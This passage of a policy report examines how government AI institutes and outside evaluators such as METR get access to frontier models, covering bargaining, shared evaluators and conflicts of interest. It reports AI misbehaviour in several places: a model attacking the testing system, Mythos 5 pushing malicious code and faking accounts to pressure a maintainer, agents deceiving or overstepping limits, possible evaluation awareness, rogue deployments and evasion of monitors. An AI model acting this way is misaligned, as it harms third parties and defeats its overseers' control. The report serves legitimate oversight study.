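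When a developer or government openly withdraws access, everyone can see that a test did not happen. It is harder to notice when an institute keeps its access by being careful not to offend Washington or a developer. The institute continues to publish reports, and other members may treat them as independent opinions.

### Legal powers to demand access

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three main bodies with the legal power to demand evidence. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if a provider's answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk at European level. It can demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, and this can include access to the source code.

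These powers were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Office has used them since, because the Act does not require it to publish its requests.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and at that point it still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. This suggests that an agency does not get prompt access just by being part of the EU, though it is weak evidence about the AI Office's powers, which ENISA does not have.

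By contrast, a developer that denies the UK institute access to its models breaks no law. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said during the September episode that an institute in this position "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing.

A legal power to demand access helps most when the developer, rather than its government, is refusing. It also reduces the developer's influence over testers, since an office that can demand the next model has less reason to soften its criticism of the current one. However, the AI Act applies to models that providers put on the European market, and its procedures do not guarantee a test before release. A model available only to American organisations might fall outside the Act. The Office would probably have had a legal route to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the general public, with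 stronger safeguards, as Fable 5.1.

European law is less useful if the American government forbids a company to share a model. A company facing both an American export ban and a European demand for access could not obey both, and might choose to leave the European market or pay a fine. Europe could still keep the model off its market, a power Britain lacks, but the Office would be deciding without having tested the model.

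The quality of access also depends on details that the Act itself does not specify. Apollo Research points out that the code of practice for developers defines adequate access for their in-house evaluators, including access to the model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get whatever the developer's own staff used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Without such a rule, access compelled by law might still be too shallow to reveal the danger.

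### Critical findings from voluntary access

The best reply to these worries is that the UK institute has published findings unfavourable to developers despite depending on voluntary access. In December 2025 it reported that testers could get around the safeguards of every system they had tried. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, softened this finding by praising progress between model generations, as the time needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours.

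In later, more pointed findings, AISI described how models cheat in its tests. In one case, AISI reports, an error had made a task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system, which set off a security alert.

The most serious example is the July cyber test. AISI (2026) names Mythos 5 as the model that submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Nobody suffered real harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports experiments in simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models.

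The institute has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes their dispute over whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The institute then published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December, which used pre-deployment testing to argue that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

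These publications show that institutes can criticise the companies whose goodwill they depend on, which rules out the simplest version of the objection. The institute published its detailed investigation of Mythos 5 on 23 October, and Anthropic still let it test Mythos 5.2 before the release on 9 November. This is some evidence that Anthropic does not punish criticism, but the testing may already have been under way when the October report appeared.

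The published findings cannot show what the institute left out, softened or lacked the access to discover. Like a list of famous regulatory failures, these examples are biased toward cases that became public, but here the cases that would reveal the problem are the ones that stay hidden. None of these findings forced a developer to cancel a release, and a developer that tolerates embarrassing research may respond differently to a finding that threatens a major product.

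Generalising from the UK institute to the rest of the network is also risky. Bloomberg has called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and it regained access after a minister lobbied the White House. Developers have reasons to want its expertise even when its findings are unwelcome. A smaller institute has less to offer them, and losing access to one major model could leave it with little to test.

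## Whether regulators should bargain for access together

A small institute that asks a developer for more time with a model has little to offer in return and little to threaten it with. Ten institutes asking together would be harder to refuse. Workers form unions for the same reason, and economists have worked out when this helps them. AI regulators also face the risk that a joint contract makes them all fail together.

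### Who has agreed what with whom

The American and British institutes each deal with developers separately. The American institute announced its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

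NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI's renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

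Britain has signed non-binding memorandums with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July. These cover more than testing, and OpenAI's includes AI in public services and investment in British infrastructure, so a government that wants deeper access may also be asking the same company for money.

No published agreement gives the international network access as a body. The companies have been quicker to act together. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, identifies it as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that its voluntary steps include internal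 controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the auditors' reports.

### The American framework

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using a classified test of the model's cyber abilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises a mandatory licence.

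The order does not mention foreign institutes. If Washington treats the UK institute as one of the other trusted partners, the order's sequence puts it after the American review. The White House asked developers to follow that sequence in September. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still could not tell in mid-October whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

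They could not tell because the framework was secret. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the document, but *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the text, testing metrics or start date. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House showed the framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework.

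In September, 28 organisations from the left and right asked for the release of the White House AI framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing the framework with only the largest companies may "enable regulatory capture", but offers no evidence that capture had happened. The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models to pass. It is harder to see why it should hide which models it reviews, for how long, and with whom it may share the results.

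The secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outside body checks either. It proposes having federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the process.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the review voluntary in name only because of the export restrictions that the US government imposed on Anthropic in June. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5. A developer that has seen this will probably feel more pressure to agree to a request from the US government than to one from Canada's.

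### The joint tests of 2024

The United States and Britain came closest to pooling their access in late 2024. Their institutes had signed a memorandum in April promising close collaboration. That autumn they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. Each institute ran its own tests, and they published the results together.

Their December report on o1 shows the value of doing this. The American institute used 40 public cybersecurity challenges, of which o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model 35 per cent. The British institute used 47 challenges, most of them not public. Of the apprentice-level ones, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model 46 per cent. Either institute's results alone would have misled readers about how o1 compared with earlier models. The samples were small, so neither difference means much,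 but readers who saw both results would at least have known to be cautious.

The two institutes shared findings more than they bargained together. The American agreements were still bilateral, and there is no public evidence that either institute got better terms because the other was involved. The arrangement also relied on good relations between the two governments, and less than two years later the White House was asking developers to withhold new models from the British institute.

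### When bargaining together pays

In *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Merger*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) studied two competing firms that each bargain with a supplier over the price of an input. They found that setting prices through bargaining greatly changes the incentives to merge. In another paper that year, on trade unions, they showed that two groups of workers who can replace each other do better in one union, while groups whose work is valuable mainly in combination can do better in separate unions.

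The same reasoning applies with the regulators as the workers and the developer as the employer. Suppose a developer wants endorsements from two regulators and every negotiation splits the gain equally. When the regulators bargain separately, the developer and each regulator assume that the other regulator will reach a deal, so they split only what the second endorsement adds.

Suppose one endorsement is worth 10 to the developer and two are worth 12. If the regulators bargain separately, each adds 2 and obtains half of that, 1. If they bargain jointly, the developer stands to lose all 12, so they obtain 6 between them. Now suppose one endorsement is worth only 2, but two are still worth 12. Each regulator then adds 10 and obtains 5 by bargaining separately, which is more than its share of the joint deal.

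| | One endorsement is worth 10, two are worth 12 | One endorsement is worth 2, two are worth 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate bargaining: each regulator obtains | 1 | 5 |
| Joint bargaining: each regulator obtains | 3 | 3 |
| Developer keeps after separate bargaining | 10 | 2 |
| Developer keeps after joint bargaining | 6 | 6 |

In general, if one endorsement is worth v₁ and two are worth v₂, separate bargaining gives the regulators v₂ − v₁ in total and joint bargaining gives them v₂/2. Joint bargaining is better for them if

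v₁ > v₂/2,

which means that the second endorsement adds less than the first. Economists call such endorsements substitutes. If the second adds more than the first, they are complements.

Both effects are stronger with more regulators. If nine endorsements are enough to satisfy everyone, a tenth adds nothing, and ten regulators who bargain separately all get nothing. At the other extreme, suppose three regulators can each block a release worth 12. Each would ask for 6, and the total of 18 is more than the release is worth. The developer will abandon the release unless the regulators lower their demands. Separate bargaining therefore stops being an advantage when too many regulators have a veto.

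An honest regulator can't accept money, so it has to bargain for things like a longer test, deeper access or the freedom to publish without the developer's approval. In return it can offer only a credible test that might go badly, because a regulator that promised a good result in exchange for access would already be captured. A developer that expects a bad result will give up less for such a test.

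### Substitutes or complements in AI

When access is voluntary and developers want endorsements for their reputation, one institute's endorsement can probably replace another's. CSIS suggested in 2024 that developers could tell customers their models had passed an institute's tests, much as carmakers advertise crash-test ratings. One good report from a respected institute would give a developer most of that benefit, and few customers would wait for a second. These institutes therefore have little leverage separately and would gain from negotiating together. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 with METR's findings but without a British test fits this account, though political pressure may explain it better.

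Tests also help developers find flaws, and a second test is more useful to them if it looks for different flaws than the first. An institute with its own methods therefore has more to bargain with, and is also less likely to repeat other institutes' mistakes.

Endorsements can be complements when each jurisdiction has the power to close its own market, but that power alone does not make them complements. Suppose two markets are worth 10 each. Access to both is worth 20, so the second adds as much as the first, and the regulators obtain 10 in total whether they bargain separately or jointly. If the developer must first spend 8 on safeguards that both regulators require, one market is worth 2 after this cost and the two together are worth 12, as in the right-hand column of the table. The regulators then do better by bargaining separately.

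That result holds only if the developer has not yet spent the 8. Money it has already spent cannot affect whether it releases the model, and it has paid most of its largest cost, training, by the time outsiders test the model. Complementary endorsements may therefore be less common in AI than a regulator with a large market would hope.

Few members of the network can bar a model from their market. The EU AI Office has the legal power to do so, and the United States has restricted a release through export controls. These two would gain the least from a joint deal and could lose by it. The other members would gain the most and would especially want these two to join, but they have the least to offer them.

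A joint deal between weaker members would also be fragile. In the first example, each regulator gets 3 from the joint deal. If one of them refused to test until the developer improved its terms, the other could settle alone, split the 10 and get 5. The developer would have good reason to suggest this. The developer also knows that refusing to test harms the public, because an institute that walks away learns nothing about the model.

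### One contract or ten

Bargaining together can give regulators more leverage yet make it less likely that any of them notices a danger. Suppose only testers with deep access can see the danger, and each of ten institutes has a 30 per cent chance of negotiating that access on its own. If the ten outcomes are independent, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one institute gets deep access. Now suppose a joint contract would raise each institute's chance to 60 per cent, but either all ten would get access or none would. Each institute would be twice as likely to get deep access, but the chance that at least one could see the danger would fall from 97 to 60 per cent.

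Separate negotiations are not really independent, however, because a developer has one legal department and one security policy and may send every institute the same terms. If it makes a single decision for everyone, ten separate contracts give only a 30 per cent chance that any institute gets deep access, and the joint contract is better.

The evidence is mixed. CAISI's renegotiation of its older agreements suggests that separate contracts can change together when one government's priorities change, though outsiders cannot compare the texts. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented, with developers setting them ad hoc for different groups. One institute might therefore get access that another could not.

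A joint contract also gives a developer fewer people to win over. A negotiating team that had come to share the developer's views could accept a short testing period on behalf of every regulator, or let the developer review every report before publication, as METR did for GPT-5. If ten regulators negotiated separate contracts, a concession by one would at first apply only in its own country.

Much would depend on who negotiated. The American institute is an obvious candidate because the main developers are American, but its position has become less secure. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been told to report informally to the White House. Its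 budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Weeks earlier, Cairncross's office had asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute.

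Critics of this arrangement fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. No one has shown that either has happened. But if CAISSI held the contract for all ten members, a decision in Washington could change the other nine's access.

### Common minimum terms

The members could instead agree on minimum terms, then each choose its own tests and negotiate separately for anything more. The terms might include a minimum testing period, access to a model's written reasoning, and the right to publish without the developer's approval. A developer that rejected the minimum would risk losing every member's test, so the institutes would keep some of the leverage of a joint deal. A captured institute could accept less for itself without lowering the terms for the others.

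The right to share findings with other members may matter most. Institutes should record their own results before exchanging them, because the protection against collusion in Laffont's model depends on neither regulator knowing what the other has found.

Developers may treat minimum terms as the maximum. Ten governments would probably settle on terms the most cautious developer could accept, and the UK institute already gets more access than that from some companies. An agreement could state that it does not limit deeper access, but a developer's lawyers could still cite it as the accepted standard.

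Secrecy makes even a modest agreement difficult. The members can't sensibly choose a minimum without knowing what each already receives, and the American order makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements. Governments could publish the length and depth of access while keeping the tests secret. This would also help institutes notice when a developer gives one of them worse terms than the others.

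Security is also a reason to limit access, because a version of a model without safeguards could be dangerous if it leaked. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent. Institutes could reduce this risk by sending their staff to one secure site to run their own tests. They would share the site's security but could still use different methods.

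Governments may prefer to share dangerous models only with close allies. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States are the only network members in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, through which they already exchange secrets. An agreement among these four would be easier to reach, but it might leave the other six members relying on reports from the four.

The strongest members need a reason to take part. For the United States, the best reason may be that its review has no outside check. If the NSA's classified test missed a danger, an institute with a different test might find it, but only if that institute had access to the model in time.

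A smaller group could also start without the United States. It would need enough respected institutes that a developer could not easily get an equally convincing endorsement elsewhere. It helps that CAISSI does not publish its test results, because developers get little public credit from unpublished tests.

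## Evaluation organisations that serve developers and governments alike

METR, whose findings Anthropic published with Mythos 5.1, also works for governments, as do a few similar organisations. Ten institutes could therefore each have their own access agreement and still get some of their information about a model from the same outside evaluators.

### The main evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no money from AI companies, but they give it extensive free access to their models. Its donors, who fund most of its work, include the UK AI Security Institute, which is also its partner. The EU AI Office pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control. METR also belongs to a NIST consortium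 and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force. It has about two dozen technical staff.

In 2025 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 3 for deception. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests models' hacking ability and sells its services to developers. Both helped test GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

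The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) opened in January 2026 under Miles Brundage. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a research digest, AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six developers. The largest newcomer is Faculty, a British AI firm now owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty, which previously worked for the UK institute.

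The same few organisations recur in developers' reports. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least five assessments of Anthropic's models or practices and three of OpenAI's, plus a joint report on Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Apollo tested all three of the 2025 models above, and SecureBio and Irregular each tested two.

These counts show that rival developers use the same evaluators, but not what share of all testing those evaluators do. They leave out private commercial testing, and Google also used smaller security firms for Gemini 3. Concentration within each subject probably matters more than concentration across the whole market. If ten evaluators each covered a different danger, the market would look crowded, but only one evaluator would be testing for each danger.

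### How one finding becomes several

Suppose METR tests a new model and finds no sign that it could escape human control. The developer quotes this finding in its own report. The UK institute, which knows METR's work well, repeats the finding and spends its limited time on other dangers. The EU AI Office reviews the developer's report using methods that METR helped it develop, and finds it adequate. An official in another country now has favourable documents from three organisations, all based on the same test.

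The official's mistake can be large. If one model in ten is dangerous, and the evaluator clears 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, one favourable finding lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2.3 per cent. An official who treats the three documents as independent findings will estimate the chance at about 0.1 per cent, which is 22 times too low.

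Nobody has shown that governments have made this mistake with METR's work, but METR's contracts and partnerships make it possible, even if nobody involved is dishonest or captured. METR refuses developers' money, which protects its judgement from the developers but doesn't make the governments' judgements independent of METR's.

A pilot in the summer of 2026 shows one way to get a second finding. AVERI and Singapore's institute each tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with their own questions, which Google could not see. The encrypted questions and model weights were brought together inside a secure part of Google's cloud, so neither side could copy the other's material. The two testers still shared some weaknesses, since Google's own services verified part of the security and the testers could not inspect all of the code. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no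 score, so other governments can learn about the method from the pilot but little about the model.

### METR's view inside four companies

In February and March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents in their own work. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning. Each also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

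METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months as the agents improved.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, and that they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks. They were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. However, the monitors did not see the researcher's notes, and would have caught the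 researcher almost at once if they had. METR therefore judged that current models, which have to plan in written reasoning, would find the same attack very hard.

These findings were unflattering, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. But they decided which private facts METR could disclose, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also withdraw without the public finding out, until it had approved its private information for publication. All four companies in the report stayed, but outsiders can't know whether another company took part and withdrew.

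METR acknowledges that this affected its work. Because it needs good relations with the companies, it offered them the silent exit and objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Regulators in every country would therefore have the same difficulty telling from the report which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards.

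I would be hard to call this capture, since METR published a serious warning and stands by its conclusions.

 It shows something milder, an honest evaluator adjusting its methods and wording to keep its access.

Redactions also make it harder for anyone else to check an evaluator. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions and to say what kinds of evidence were missing. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A government without the same access can't interpret it independently, so it can only accept or ignore METR's interpretation.

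### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's three weeks at Anthropic as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. An embedded evaluator gets roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the company's offices. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and the agreed scope excluded how its behaviour had arisen in training.

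In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon did the same. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) describes a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for hosting evaluators in this way.

The two companies then disagreed with evaluators about what the public could read. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication to protect trade secrets, though a trade secret can also be evidence of risk.

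Anthropic's eventual terms with METR were better than that report suggested. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in mid-October, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published the heavily redacted assessment described above, so even narrow categories can cover a lot of evidence.

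Reuters also reports a proposal to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, and it would push developers towards different evaluators, whose mistakes might differ. But an evaluator embedded at only one developer would depend on that company for nearly everything it knew, and would have more to lose from a dispute with it. It also couldn't compare one company's safeguards with another's.

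### When the developer pays

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is a more familiar kind of conflict of interest. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that no standards yet covered what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

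The fee may matter less than the rest of the relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Anthropic, 2025). An unfavourable evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt a product that Accenture helps its clients adopt. Faculty's specialists may well resist that pressure, but governments should know about it before they rely on the results.

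AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum updated in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. It covers access to models, pay that depends on the result, and recusal of people with a personal stake. The rules on pay and recusal address the most obvious routes to capture. They protect an evaluator from its client, but they would not stop five governments from relying on the same evaluator. Staff of METR and other leading evaluators helped write AEF-1. They know the practical problems but also have an interest in what counts as independent.

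Payment can distort results even if the evaluator never lies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market over 40 monthly rounds with six developers, one evaluator, one regulator, funders, a news outlet and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, the evaluator became a business, and developers could pay to submit several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Paying developers also got early information about how new tests would be scored.

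Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. If a developer runs ten equally good versions of a model on the same test, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level. Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a popular leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

The simulation's results are weak. In 30 pairs of runs where simple rules controlled every participant, selling access made the market slightly more concentrated, but chance could easily explain the difference. In each of two pairs where language models made the main decisions, the market became less concentrated, the gap between test scores and customers' satisfaction grew by about 0.01 on the simulation's scale, and developers spent slightly less of their budgets on safety. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. Because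 it has only one evaluator and one regulator, it also can't show whether capture would spread through a network.

### Laws that create work for evaluators

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several American laws and bills that would give evaluators an official role.

| Law or proposal | Status in late 2026 | What it requires or offers | Who approves evaluators |
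|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | Official designation for evaluators, with no duty on developers to use them | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May 2026 | A voluntary pilot with up to five evaluators | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | No named authority |
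| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Audits of frontier models twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Assessments of very large developers twice a year | Department of Commerce |

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to pay for audits. Its law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of them. The law will probably bring more auditors into the market, since METR and AVERI don't accept developers' money. Consultancies and accounting firms are the obvious candidates for the paid work. AVERI endorsed the bill, although its payment policy limits what it could earn from it.

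More evaluators do not necessarily mean better protection. A developer that chooses its own auditor needs only one lenient firm, just as carmakers needed only one lenient European authority to approve their diesel cars. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary and gives companies some legal advantage in civil cases if they pass, so they have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

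Official approval could also entrench the existing evaluators. California asks evaluators to show expertise, independence and documented methods, which an organisation with years of access to frontier models can do more easily than a newcomer. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover everyday harms as well as catastrophes, which would bring in people with other backgrounds. But the laws that require audits focus on catastrophic risks, where METR and its peers are already strongest.

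The federal proposals would add another shared cause of capture, because one department would decide who may evaluate every large American developer. Staff at CAISI's successor, CAISSI, already report informally to the White House, so an administration could use licences to exclude evaluators it disliked. Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have already been attacked over their ties to the effective altruism movement. The discussion draft would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which might attract more evaluators but would remove one reason for them to be careful.

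### The case for a few strong evaluators

Supporters of the present arrangement can reply that few groups are able to do this work. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model. METR therefore has to compete with developers for the researchers it needs. Spreading those researchers across ten small organisations might leave no organisation able to challenge a developer's claims.

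An evaluator that works with several developers also learns things that none of those developers knows. Apollo argues that detecting deceptive models has little to do with making a better product, so an outside evaluator could build this expertise across companies without giving any of them a commercial advantage.

METR's record suggests that experience also brings bargaining power. In 2025, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. By the following spring, four developers had given up the right to approve a joint report, and in October Anthropic agreed to publication without a veto. Besides METR's size and reputation, political pressure and a series of incidents with AI agents probably helped, but a new evaluator would have struggled to get the same terms.

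This is a good argument for keeping METR strong, but a weaker one for relying on it alone. Suppose METR misses 10 per cent of dangers and a less skilled evaluator misses half. If their misses are independent and either can raise an effective alarm, together they miss only 5 per cent. Even a much worse second evaluator is therefore useful, as long as it doesn't take staff or access away from METR. The benefit shrinks if the second evaluator hires METR's former researchers and copies their methods, because it will then tend to miss the same dangers.

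## The small pool of experts and the donors who fund it

New evaluators and institutes can hardly avoid hiring from the existing ones or from the developers, because few other people can do the work. The UK institute has just over 100 technical specialists, and METR has about two dozen. If each of the other nine network members has 25 people, which is probably a high estimate, the institutes and METR employ about 350 people altogether.

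Developers can outbid all of them. Even Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, struggles to compete. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that some people the funder tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a large AI company. In 2025 the UK institute advertised its most senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below those salaries.

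One training programme, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), supplies much of the field. It began with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each. MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Coefficient, alumni make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. If the programme has a blind spot, its alumni could carry it to developers, evaluators and regulators alike. However, nobody has published how many staff at the government institutes trained there.

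The pool could be larger. MATS accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so each cohort of 100 draws about 1,400 to 2,500 applicants. Training places and experienced supervisors seem to be scarcer than people who want to do the work.

### Careers that cross between developers, evaluators and governments

Paul Christiano led a safety research team at OpenAI and then founded the non-profit from which METR grew. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and in 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK institute. Jade Leung, who became the UK institute's chief technology officer, also came from OpenAI.

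Funders' staff also move to other organizations in the field. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), joined Anthropic in January 2025. Ajeya Cotra left Coefficient for METR the same year, and Joe Carlsmith left it for Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, maps similar links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. For example, Page Hedley, who now heads forum member Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was a fellow at a Georgetown University think tank and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, another large funder.

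These moves show that an evaluator, the company it evaluates and the government that reads its report may all employ people who used to work together. The jobs these people hope to get, the beliefs they share or their personal ties could bias their judgements in the same direction. None of the moves is evidence of wrongdoing. People who have worked at a developer know where its weaknesses are likely to be, and an institute that refused to hire them would have few experienced candidates.

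### The prospect of a job with a developer

While METR was assessing how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, which METR itself disclosed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that the evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, would not have caught this. The standard's employment question covers only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, so METR could correctly answer no.

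The same question doesn't cover recent jobs. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks its authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Research on other industries gives mixed evidence on whether such moves make officials lenient. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. On average, lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the commission had enforced the law more aggressively, probably because tough cases demonstrate the skills those firms want. The study also found some conditions in which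 lawyers seemed to be currying favour.

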